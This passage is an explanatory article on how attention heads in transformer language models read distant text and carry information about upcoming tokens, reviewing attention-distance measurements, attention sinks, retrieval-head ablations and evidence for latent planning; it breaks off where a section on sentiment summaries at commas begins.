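# Attention heads, long-range context and look-ahead in language models, and the comparison with memory and planning

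## What an attention head does, and what would count as a summary or a plan

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling program picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. This procedure doesn't require an outline, yet a model can bring back a character from the opening of a story under the right name, or end the second line of a couplet on a rhyme.

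Researchers who study how these models work internally attribute part of this ability to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads fetch or gather distant text, and some appear to carry information that bears on text still to come. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares heads with the human mind, sorting the known ones by four stages of human thought, from recalling knowledge to preparing an expression. Whether words such as "memory" and "planning" fit depends on what a head computes and on what evidence would show that it summarises or prepares anything.

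### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

These models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately, so only attention lets one token's vector affect another's.

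Each part of a layer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*; other authors call it the hidden state at a token. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128. Many heads can therefore store different things in the same vector, and what a head adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest token into probabilities for the next token.

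Models differ in their number of layers, so findings about "late" layers can be compared across models only by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's layer count. Layer 30 is halfway up a model with 60 layers but close to the top of a model with 32.

### The attention formula

At token i, a head multiplies the vector xᵢ by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the vector xⱼ of every token j up to and including i by two more learned matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what would be useful at token i, the key describes what token j has to offer, and the value is the content that moves if the two match. The head then computes a score, a weight and an output:

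sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running from 1 to i

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_V xⱼ)

Here d is the number of entries in a query. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores leave almost no gradient for training. The second line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The output matrix W_O turns the blended values back into a vector of full width, which the model adds to the residual stream at token i.

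Suppose the text so far is "Maria lost keys because", and a head at "because" gives the three earlier tokens the invented scores 2, 0 and 1. A real head would also score "because" itself. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72, and dividing them by their total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Suppose also that each token's value has two entries, one marking a female person and one marking a plural thing. The values are (3, 0) for "Maria", (0, 0) for "lost" and (0, 2) for "keys", so the weighted sum is about (2.0, 0.49). Later layers can use the large first entry to raise the probability of "she".

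With the same arithmetic, the head would copy the value of "Maria" if that token had nearly all the weight, and would write the average of all three values, a crude summary, if the weights were equal. An attention head can reach "Maria" in one operation whether it is three tokens away or three thousand, whereas in the recurrent networks that came before transformers, a signal had to pass through every position in between. However, averaging blurs detail, and Vaswani and colleagues give each layer several heads partly to counteract this.

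### Where a head attends and what it writes

The scores depend on W_Q and W_K, and the content the head moves depends on W_V and W_O. Elhage and colleagues therefore divide each head into a query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends there. In the example, the value of "lost" is zero, so even a weight of 0.9 on "lost" would have added nothing to the head's output. In trained models, some tokens, usually the first in the text, receive a great deal of attention but contribute little content. Researchers call them attention sinks.

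Elhage and colleagues found an error in very small models that illustrates this division. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query-key circuit can only make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the output-value circuit can only raise the probability of "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep", so the head cannot match each preposition to its noun.

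Larger models ease these limits by chaining heads across layers. A head in a later layer reads vectors that earlier heads have already changed. If an earlier head has written information about "Maria" into the vector at "because", a later head can pick it up by attending to "because" without attending to "Maria". An earlier head's output can also change a later head's queries or keys, and therefore where it attends. So a head that attends to a comma may be collecting information from the whole clause before it, and a map of attention weights will not show this.

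### Reading backwards, preparing forwards

An attention head never attends to later tokens. While a model generates text, those tokens do not exist yet. During training they do, because the model processes whole passages at once, but the causal mask sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. A "forward-looking" head can therefore only be one that carries information from the text so far that will be useful for later text.

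Training encourages models to produce such information. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training signal as a sum over pairs of positions i and j, with j at or after i. Each term measures how the computation at token i affects the prediction error at token j. The terms where j equals i train that computation to improve the immediate prediction, and the terms where j is later train it to improve later predictions.

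Wu and colleagues draw two explanations from this for why a hidden state might hold something useful for later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it will help at later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. With breadcrumbs, whatever best serves the current prediction happens to be useful later too. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", adapted from a test item in Hanna and Ameisen (2026), *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, can illustrate both. At "records", the next token is "is", and predicting it doesn't require working out the occupation. If the model works out the occupation there anyway, only to help with later tokens, that is pre-caching. At "is", the occupation determines whether the next word is "a" or "an". If the model computes the occupation for that reason and then reuses it to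 write "accountant", it has used breadcrumbs.

### The tools and what they can show

The simplest evidence is the attention weights. A high weight shows that the head attended to a token, but not what information it took from that token or whether the output depended on it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) apply a single matrix and a softmax to the state at the end of a couplet's first line to predict the rhyme word that the model will write several tokens later. Success shows that the state contains the information in a form the classifier can read, but not that the model uses it. Ma and Rui explain that if the newline token attends strongly to the last word of the line, its state will hold traces of that word whether or not any later computation uses them. A flexible probe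 can also memorise its labels, so its accuracy means little without a baseline.

Ablation goes further by intervening in the model. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much performance drops. A drop shows that the model needed the component for something on those inputs. But a single activation carries many facts (that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark), and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablation does not show which of them mattered. They also warn against concluding much from the absence of a drop, because some models have backup heads that take over when the usual head is ablated. In one measurement they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

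Activation patching replaces an internal state instead of removing it. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one state with its stored counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the model used it. The comparison does not test anything the two prompts share, such as the language and the kind of question, so the result holds only for the contrast the researcher chose.

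The direction of the swap also matters. Copying a state from a normal run into a spoiled one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the spoiled run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, spoiling one changes nothing, but restoring either one repairs the output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching and ablation can disagree in a similar way. If two heads each add half a point in favour of "Rome", deleting one leaves half a point and the answer stands, but replacing one's contribution with a full point in favour of "Paris" flips the answer. A researcher who ran only the deletion would call the head dispensable, and one who ran only the replacement would call it decisive.

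Path patching restricts the swap to a single route between components. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher changes a sending head's output, holds the other heads at their normal outputs, and records what a chosen receiver then computes. The researcher inserts only that result into a final, otherwise normal run. If the model's output shifts, this shows that the sender influences it through that receiver without help from any head in between. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish this from a case in which the sender acts on the output directly and the second component merely amplifies the effect.

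Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state while the model is writing. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) take the average state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5 and add the result to the state at one token. If the next line then rhymes with "pain", later computation responds to that direction at that token. Maar and colleagues infer that the state there held a representation of the coming rhyme. The direction comes from differences that the model itself produces, which gives the inference some support. But the addition is 1.5 times the average natural difference, so steering is somewhat weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily uses its states than patching in a state from a real run.

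### Five claims of rising strength

The idea that attention heads summarise distant text and prepare for text to come contains at least five claims:

1. A head reads far back in the text.
2. What it writes condenses many tokens.
3. Hidden states contain information about text that the model has yet to write.
4. The model uses that information when it writes the later text.
5. The information also shapes the words before the target, so that they lead up to it.

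Attention weights can support only the claim that a head reads far back. To show that the head condenses what it reads, a researcher has to examine what it writes and what the model loses without it. Probes can show that information about later text is present, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention (ablation, patching or steering). Showing that the model plans also takes an intervention, and the researcher must then check the words leading up to the target as well as the target itself.

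Researchers disagree about where in this list planning begins. Dong, Zhou and colleagues, in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, call it planning when probes can read features of the coming answer from the prompt's hidden states, such as its length or the choice of a character in a story. Hanna and Ameisen consider this criterion much too loose. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes the same token, or of one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and neither task requires a plan. Ma and Rui require more than a probe. Their "causally active planning site" is a token position and layer where swapping the hidden state for one from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. This shows that the model uses the hidden state to produce the rhyme, but the test doesn't require the words leading up to the rhyme to change.

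Hanna and Ameisen define "latent planning" as forward and backward planning without a written-out plan. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write it at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that fits. For example, a representation of "accountant" at the token "is" shows forward planning if it causes the model to write "accountant" later, and backward planning if it also causes the model to write "an" first. Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of "Austin" may already exist at "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would very likely write "is" after "Texas" anyway, so that word doesn't depend on the representation of "Austin".

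The distinction between forward and backward planning does not match the one between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. If the model computes "Austin" at "Texas" for later use, and this does not help it predict "is", it is pre-caching without backward planning. Computing "accountant" at "is" can meet both planning conditions while helping to predict the very next token, so it needs no pre-caching. A model that Wu and colleagues would class as leaving breadcrumbs could therefore still plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. Their definition sets strict causal conditions but requires little distance, since a lead-up of one word, "an", is enough.

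## Attention measurements: which heads look far back, and in which layers

The easiest of the five claims to check is that some heads attend to text far back in the passage. Researchers can record the attention weights as the model processes a passage and measure how far back they fall. A large set of measurements from 2026 found distant attention at every depth, although the heads whose distant attention helps to predict the next word are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The first measurements, which were smaller, had supported the common claim that early layers attend to neighbouring words and later layers bring in distant text.

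### The early measurements

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head, they averaged the distance between tokens over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, weighting each pair of tokens by the attention between them:

mean distance = Σ Aᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ Aᵢⱼ

Attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers, but heads in the same layer differed a great deal. In the first layer, one head attended mainly to the current token, while another spread its attention about evenly over all earlier tokens. The sentences averaged only 27.7 tokens, so the result can't show which layers attend to text a page back.

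An early test on Pythia, a family of open models, compared hidden states instead of attention weights. The researchers ran the model on a long passage, then on only its last few tokens, and compared the two hidden states at the final token, layer by layer. If early layers handle only nearby text, removing the distant text should barely change their hidden states. With five tokens kept, the two states were most alike in the early layers, and their similarity fell gradually over about the first ten layers before levelling off. But the states already differed after the first layer, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't make them match either, so even the first layer brings in some information from further back. The curves for five and ten tokens also fell over the same layers, whereas they should have fallen at different depths if some layers specialised in the nearest few words and later ones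 in slightly more distant words.

### Attention sinks

A head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is useful to it, so it puts the unneeded weight on an attention sink. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and that some heads put more than 97% of their attention there. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, reports a similar figure, 60%, for Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The 60% includes attention to the marker that opens the text, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any token that takes more than 5% of the attention in a passage.

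Sinks can ruin an average distance. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a sink 1,000 tokens back, 0.3 on the previous token and 0.1 on a token 10 back. Its mean distance is

0.6 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 601.3 tokens.

Without the sink, the remaining weights rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, and the mean distance is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25 tokens.

A head that reads almost nothing beyond the last few words therefore looks like a long-range head. The error also grows as the text gets longer. If the sink were 2,000 tokens back, the same weights would give a mean distance of 1,201.3.

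Because the share of attention on sinks varies by layer, sinks can also create or hide a trend in attention distance across layers. In GPT-2 small, heads in the first layers attend little to the first token, so including it would have exaggerated the increase in distance with depth that Vig and Belinkov found. They excluded it, so sinks don't explain the increase. In Mistral-7B, sinks receive 84% of the attention at layer 2 (counting from 0) but only 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. An average that includes sinks could therefore make layer 2 look exceptionally long-range.

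Sinks still matter to the model. Oskin took the weight that heads put on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. At layers 0 and 8, the two Oskin reports, this harmed the model's predictions more than setting a head's output to zero. A sink lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream, and forcing the same weight onto ordinary tokens adds noise. Heads differ widely in how often they rely on sinks, and a quarter of them put at least 90% of their weight on sinks at more than a fifth of the tokens Oskin examined.

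### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin's main measurement covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. There were 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, and Oskin recorded where the heads attended from 102,400 token positions. After removing the sinks, Oskin sorted the remaining attention by the kind of token it fell on:

| Where the attention falls | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
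| The current token and the eight before it | 33.4% |
| Tokens 9 to 64 back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence and paragraph starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |
| Induction: the token that followed an earlier match for the current token or its hidden state | 3.4% |
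| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and the tokens just before them | 2.5% |

About half of the non-sink attention goes to tokens within 64 positions of the current one. Distant content words get 18.4% of non-sink attention, or about 7% of all attention including sinks.

These proportions barely change with depth. In every group of layers Oskin compared, distant content words received 18–19% of the non-sink attention, and the current and nearby tokens received 48–57%. This is evidence against the idea that attention beyond the sentence is specific to the later layers. It is consistent with Vig and Belinkov's results, because nearly everything they could measure within a sentence falls inside the 64 tokens that Oskin counts as near.

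Of the 1,024 heads, 490 gave their largest share of attention to distant content words. Every layer had some of these heads, which made up 57% of the heads in layers 15 to 22 and 45% elsewhere. These counts don't establish that the heads pick out particular distant words. Near the end of a passage, almost 2,000 tokens are at least 65 positions back, far more than in any of the nearer bands, so a head that spread its attention thinly over the whole passage would still give much of it to distant content words. Most heads do spread their attention, and the median head's largest category holds only 23% of its non-sink attention.

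Oskin also tested whether distant attention helps to predict the next token. The test takes the earlier occurrence of the current token that a set of heads attends to, and guesses that the same token will follow it again. At "said the", for example, heads attended to an earlier "the" hundreds of tokens back, in "said my convict to the sergeant", so the guess was "sergeant". Oskin added these guesses to a simple forecaster based on word patterns, and measured how much more often its top choice matched Mistral-7B's. With the best 16 heads, agreement rose by about 1.6 percentage points. Always copying from the most recent occurrence added only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that used the text alone added just under 1. The heads' attention therefore carries information that simple text matching misses, though the gain is small.

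Oskin chose the 16 heads separately on each half of the novels, and 13 were chosen both times. All 13 are in layers 15 to 22, a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.7. A broader search for heads that forecast well in this way found 40, of which 37 were in layers 15 to 22 or 25 to 31. In a separate test with a code hidden far back in a document, attention to the distant text peaked at layer 15. These results give the claim about later layers some support, but only for a small set of heads that copy useful words, and these begin around the middle of the model. They resemble what other researchers call retrieval heads, which bring content from a distant passage to the token being written. Oskin did not ablate any of these heads, so it is not known whether the model depends on them.

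The 17.3% that falls on distant function words and punctuation is harder to interpret. Oskin concludes that these tokens act much like sinks, because copying from them hardly improved the forecasts. But a comma that held a summary of its clause would fail that test too, since a summary need not indicate which word comes next. Oskin is probably right about the heads that account for most of this attention. They are in layer 0, where no earlier head has written anything into the comma's vector, so it cannot contain a summary of the clause, though in later layers it could. Counting every newline as a sink has a similar problem, because it would exclude any attention to newlines that did hold summaries.

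### Differences between models

Oskin's layer numbers come from one model, and a comparison of 67 open models suggests caution in applying them to others. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) defines a head's marginal attention to a token as the average weight the head gives the token, multiplied by the size of what the head writes when it attends there. An attention sink with a tiny value therefore counts for little, even if it receives a lot of weight.

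Summing marginal attention over heads gives each token in a document a score. The highest-scoring tokens were largely the same across models. The rank correlation between one model and the consensus of the others averaged 0.87, where 1 means an identical order, and it was 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. Summing marginal attention over tokens instead shows how much each head contributes. Maiorca and colleagues averaged these contributions within ten bands of relative depth to compare models with different numbers of heads. For any one model, the resulting profile was almost the same on two halves of the documents, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between models of different architectures was only 0.37.

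This measures how much the heads at each depth write, not how far back they attend, so it doesn't test the depth claim directly. It does mean that different models can respond to the same words at different depths. The documents were at most 2,048 tokens long, the same length as Oskin's passages, so neither measurement covers the tens of thousands of tokens that current models can read.

### How far back a layer's state reaches

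Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured the effect of distant words without using attention weights at all. They ran GPT-2 small on 600-word sequences, swapped one word for another plausible one, and recorded how much each unit's response changed at that position and at every later one. Averaged over many swaps, the change at each distance Δ gives the unit's integration window. They scaled it to 1 at the swapped word itself and found that a mixture of two curves fitted it best:

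influence(Δ) ≈ c / (Δ + 1)ᵃ + (1 − c) · exp(−bΔ)

The second term becomes negligible within a few words, while the first has a long tail. The weight c on the long tail rose from a median of 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11, and the tail lengthened as the value of a fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12. At 100 words after the swap, the first term has dropped to 0.9% of its starting value with the larger a and to 9.4% with the smaller. In LLaMA, a larger model from Meta, the same lengthening came mostly from an increase in c.

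Later layers also responded to sentence boundaries. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences, without punctuation or capitals, and found that in later layers a word's influence dropped when the next sentence began, by more than distance alone would explain. The effect was smaller in natural paragraphs. An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows and no boundary effect, so training produces both patterns. We would expect a model that condenses text as it goes to group words by sentence, but the swap shows only that a word affected the later state, not what information about the word that state kept.

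Longer windows in later layers are consistent with Oskin's flat proportions because hidden states accumulate information. Suppose every head in a 12-layer model attended exactly 10 tokens back. A token's vector could contain information from 10 tokens back after one layer, 20 after two, and 120 after twelve. The integration window would lengthen at every layer even though all heads had the same reach. The Pythia test also compared accumulated states, so both results show that later states depend on more distant text, but not which heads retrieved the information.

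Some condensing begins as early as the first layer. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies six heads in GPT-2 small whose attention fades gradually over about 50 previous tokens. Their combined output is close to a bag of tokens, a crude summary that records which tokens occurred recently but largely ignores their order.

### Reading a plan from the rhythm of attention

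In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) look for signs of planning in attention. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on school mathematics problems and sorted its heads by mean attention distance. They called the heads with the shortest distances (the bottom 30%, for example) local and those with the longest global. They used the local heads to calculate how far back each token attends, and the global heads to calculate how much attention each token later receives.

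Local heads tend to attend to nearby tokens within a familiar phrase and to look further back when a new phrase begins. Li and colleagues call the tokens where this reach peaks "preplan" tokens, and call tokens that receive heavy attention from later ones "anchors". They describe a rhythm in which the model looks back, writes an introductory token, and then writes an anchor that organises the next steps. In a sample of 70 problems, 52.5% of anchor peaks came at or just after a preplan peak, compared with 36.9% when they shuffled the positions. The pairing was more common than chance, but nearly half of the anchor peaks did not fit the rhythm.

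The measurements also have problems. The formula for sorting heads treats the first token like any other, so a head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink there can count as global. This probably doesn't explain all the anchors, because the peaks coincided 61% of the time with those from heads that Li and colleagues picked out by a different criterion, against 22% by chance. They capped the look-back measure at 10 tokens in their training experiments, so a peak there may mean only that the heads attended to the previous clause. The model was also less certain of the next token at these peaks. A simpler explanation is that attention to earlier text helps the model predict the next token when the last few words don't settle it, which would involve no preparation for anything beyond that token.

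Li and colleagues replaced a token with one of the model's other likely choices, let the model continue, and measured the overlap in content words between the new continuation and the original. The overlap was 0.534 after changes at anchors and 0.631 after changes at tokens that received little later attention, so the anchors do affect later text. But the experiment changed a written word, and later text can depend on a written word without any plan. If a solution contains "12" and someone changes it to "15", the following arithmetic will change too. To show that a preplan token prepares the anchor, a researcher would have to change the hidden state at the preplan token, keep the written words the same, and see whether a different anchor follows.

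Li and colleagues used the two measures to give certain tokens more weight in reinforcement learning, which raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.2. They describe the rhythm as a regularity in attention, not a complete theory of how models reason.

Even better measurements of attention weights would not settle whether a model is planning, because a head could attend just as strongly to a newline that holds a chosen rhyme word as to one that holds only some information about the previous line. A plan can also form without a distinctive attention pattern, since the feed-forward network at a single token could compute it from information already there.

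Attention pooled over many heads is a fair guide to which tokens matter. In a small Qwen model, Maiorca and colleagues found a correlation of 0.635 between a token's marginal attention and how strongly small changes to that token would affect the model's outputs. They also found that attention during ordinary reading can be a poor guide to what a model will need later. To save memory, they discarded most of the keys and values stored from earlier text, setting the amount kept for each head by its marginal attention. The method did worse than a standard one, which divides the memory afresh for each document, when they measured attention during ordinary reading. But when they measured it while the model was repeating a document back, Qwen3-8B scored 73.3 on a long-context benchmark with a sixteenth of its stored context, against 46.5 for the standard method.

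## Switching heads off: retrieving and condensing distant text

Ablating attention heads, or switching them off, shows whether a model depends on the distant text they read, which attention weights alone don't show. Researchers have used ablation to study two things that heads might do with distant text. One is retrieval, in which a head brings content from a distant passage to the current token. The evidence for this is strong, because models answer questions about long documents badly once researchers ablate a small set of heads. The other is condensation, in which heads gather information from a stretch of text into a single token's hidden state, where heads in later layers can read it. The evidence for condensation comes mostly from short texts and concerns groups of heads spread over several layers.

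### Heads that copy from a distant passage

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence (the needle) somewhere in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

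As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token under two conditions. The token must belong to the needle, and the position with the head's highest attention weight must lie in the needle and hold that same token. The head's score is then

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

If the needle has ten tokens and the head's highest weight falls on the matching token for nine of them, the score is 0.9. Wu, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. That cut-off is a convention, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats it as a setting the researcher chooses.

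Few heads passed in the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models tested. Between 3% and 6% scored above 0.1, fewer than 1% scored above 0.5, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero. Further training hardly changes which heads pass. The scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in its chat or long-context version.

The percentage of heads that are retrieval heads may depend on how wide the heads are, though. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models that are identical except that some have many narrow heads and others have fewer, wider ones. The models with wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of their total. They also retrieved better from long contexts.

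In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted for texts of 80,000 tokens, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6% after Wu, Wang and colleagues ablated the 20 highest-scoring retrieval heads, and 94.7% after they ablated 20 random heads. Once they had ablated more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, performance fell below 50%. The model still wrote fluently, but when asked about San Francisco, it recommended going to the beach instead of the sandwich and park mentioned in the hidden sentence. With fewer heads ablated, its answer sometimes included the sandwich but not the park, which suggests that different heads retrieve different parts of the sentence.

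Retrieval heads also matter outside this artificial test. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about recent news articles, ablating 50 retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, to 47.5, and ablating 100 lowered it to 32.3. The score stayed above 55 with random heads ablated or with none ablated.

Results on school mathematics problems are harder to interpret. When the model wrote out its reasoning, ablating 100 retrieval heads cut its accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, but ablating 100 random heads also cut it to 21.3%, so part of the drop comes from losing that many heads of any kind. Wu, Wang and colleagues also report that ablation made little difference when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. On these problems, however, its accuracy without written reasoning was below 3% before ablation, so it could not have fallen much.

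### Heads that use a passage without copying it

The copying rule misses heads that attend to one word and contribute another. Suppose a text says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks which character has been to Paris. When the model writes "Yuki", a head may be attending to "Eiffel Tower". The rule doesn't count that head because the words don't match, even if the head supplied the name. It could have supplied the name if earlier heads had already added information at "Tower" about who lives beside the tower.

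Some researchers have dropped the matching requirement. *DySCO* (2026), for example, uses "query-focused" retrieval heads, which other researchers identified by how much attention passes between a question and the relevant context. Their method still measures only where a head attends.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) measures a head's output with a method called LOCOS, which is based on how the model chooses its next token. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector u, and the dot product of u with the model's final state gives that token's logit, the raw score that softmax converts into a probability. A head directly helps to produce "Yuki" if its output points in the same direction as the u for "Yuki".

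The first step calculates how much the head adds to the answer's logit by reading each earlier token j:

φⱼ = u · (Aⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ)

Here Aⱼ is the head's attention weight on token j, and the rest of the bracket is the output the head would produce if it attended only to that token. If that output is at right angles to u, φⱼ is zero however strongly the head attends to token j.

The second step compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has n of the N tokens, the contrast is

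contrast = Σ φⱼ (inside the needle) − n / (N − n) × Σ φⱼ (outside it)

The second term is the average contribution of a stretch of n tokens elsewhere. Subtracting it filters out heads that raise the answer's logit regardless of which text they attend to, perhaps because the answer is a common word. Finally, LOCOS averages the contrast over all answer tokens in trials that the model got right.

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for a 12-token needle in a context of 3,000 tokens. A head puts an attention weight of only 0.08 on the landmark token, but what it reads there adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". All 12 needle tokens together add 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the contrast is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. If a head put a weight of 0.30 on the landmark but wrote nothing in the direction of "Yuki", that token would add nothing to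 the head's contrast.

To ablate a head, they replaced its query with the average of its queries over 50 trials. The head still produces output, but its query no longer adapts to the text at hand. They tested the models on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require inferences like the one about Paris, with contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The copying rule identifies heads poorly on these questions, and even the best head's copying score falls from 0.97 on an ordinary needle test to 0.03. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new trials. ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer the model's output contains in the right order, from 0 to 1.

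| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 with the highest LOCOS scores | 0.000 |
| 50 chosen by the same contrast, using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| 50 with the highest copying scores on an ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| 50 with the highest copying scores on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Random heads (5 to 50) | 0.358–0.402 |

On NoLiMa, replacing the copying rule with a contrast of attention weights lowers the result from 0.337 to 0.148, and measuring what the heads write accounts for the rest of the drop. The second change doesn't help in every model. Gema and colleagues tested six models. In three, LOCOS found heads whose removal did more damage than those found by attention alone, and in two the methods did about equally well. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better when they ablated 20 or more heads.

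LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them would be expected to lower it. To test whether this alone explained the harm, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative contrasts, which also contribute strongly to the answer's logit but mainly by reading text outside the needle. This did no more harm than ablating random heads, so the harm from ablating the heads LOCOS selects depends on their contribution coming from the needle.

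With the top LOCOS heads ablated, the model could still name the country a city belongs to, answer popular trivia questions, and add or subtract two numbers at close to its normal accuracy, so the ablation had not simply broken the model. The heads are therefore needed for using text in the context, and much less for recalling what the model learned in training or for doing arithmetic.

Ablating the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B sharply lowered accuracy on two benchmarks that were not used to select them. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which asks questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Ablating random heads changed either score by no more than 0.05. BABILong is closer to following a story. In one item, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, picks it up again and walks to the kitchen, with other characters' movements in between, and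 the model has to say where the football is.

On MuSiQue, however, ablating the heads chosen by the copying rule did more damage than ablating the LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. Ablating the LOCOS heads also harmed ordinary copying in five of the six models, though less than it harmed answers on NoLiMa. So LOCOS finds heads that the copying rule misses, but it doesn't isolate a class of heads that handle only meaning.

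In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads (the heads in a group share keys and values) lie in layers 29 to 34 of 36, a relative depth of about 0.8 to 0.95. They are later than the forecasting heads Oskin found in Mistral-7B, which lie at 0.5 to 0.7. The other two Qwen3 models also have their top groups in the last quarter of their layers, and Gemma-3-27B has them between 0.66 and 0.85. But in OLMo-3.1-32B the top groups extend from 0.42 to 0.89, and in Gemma-3-12B from the first layer to the last.

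LOCOS is also likely to favour late layers, because it counts only what a head adds directly to the final state. It misses earlier heads whose output helps only after a later layer has transformed it. As a check, Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B, which also captures indirect effects. The ten most influential heads were again in the upper layers, from 22 to 35, but only two of them were among the top ten by LOCOS. The group of 50 clearly matters to the model, but a high score for a single head is much weaker evidence that this head matters.

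### Summaries stored in commas and repeated nouns

A retrieval head can find a fact at a token other than the words that stated it, so a model can condense earlier text into a few tokens. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models collect information about sentiment at commas, full stops and repeated nouns, which have no sentiment of their own. They call this the summarization motif.

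Their simplest example is a prompt for GPT-2 small: "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model should continue with a word such as "great". By path patching, and by examining where heads attended, they traced the sentiment through nine heads:

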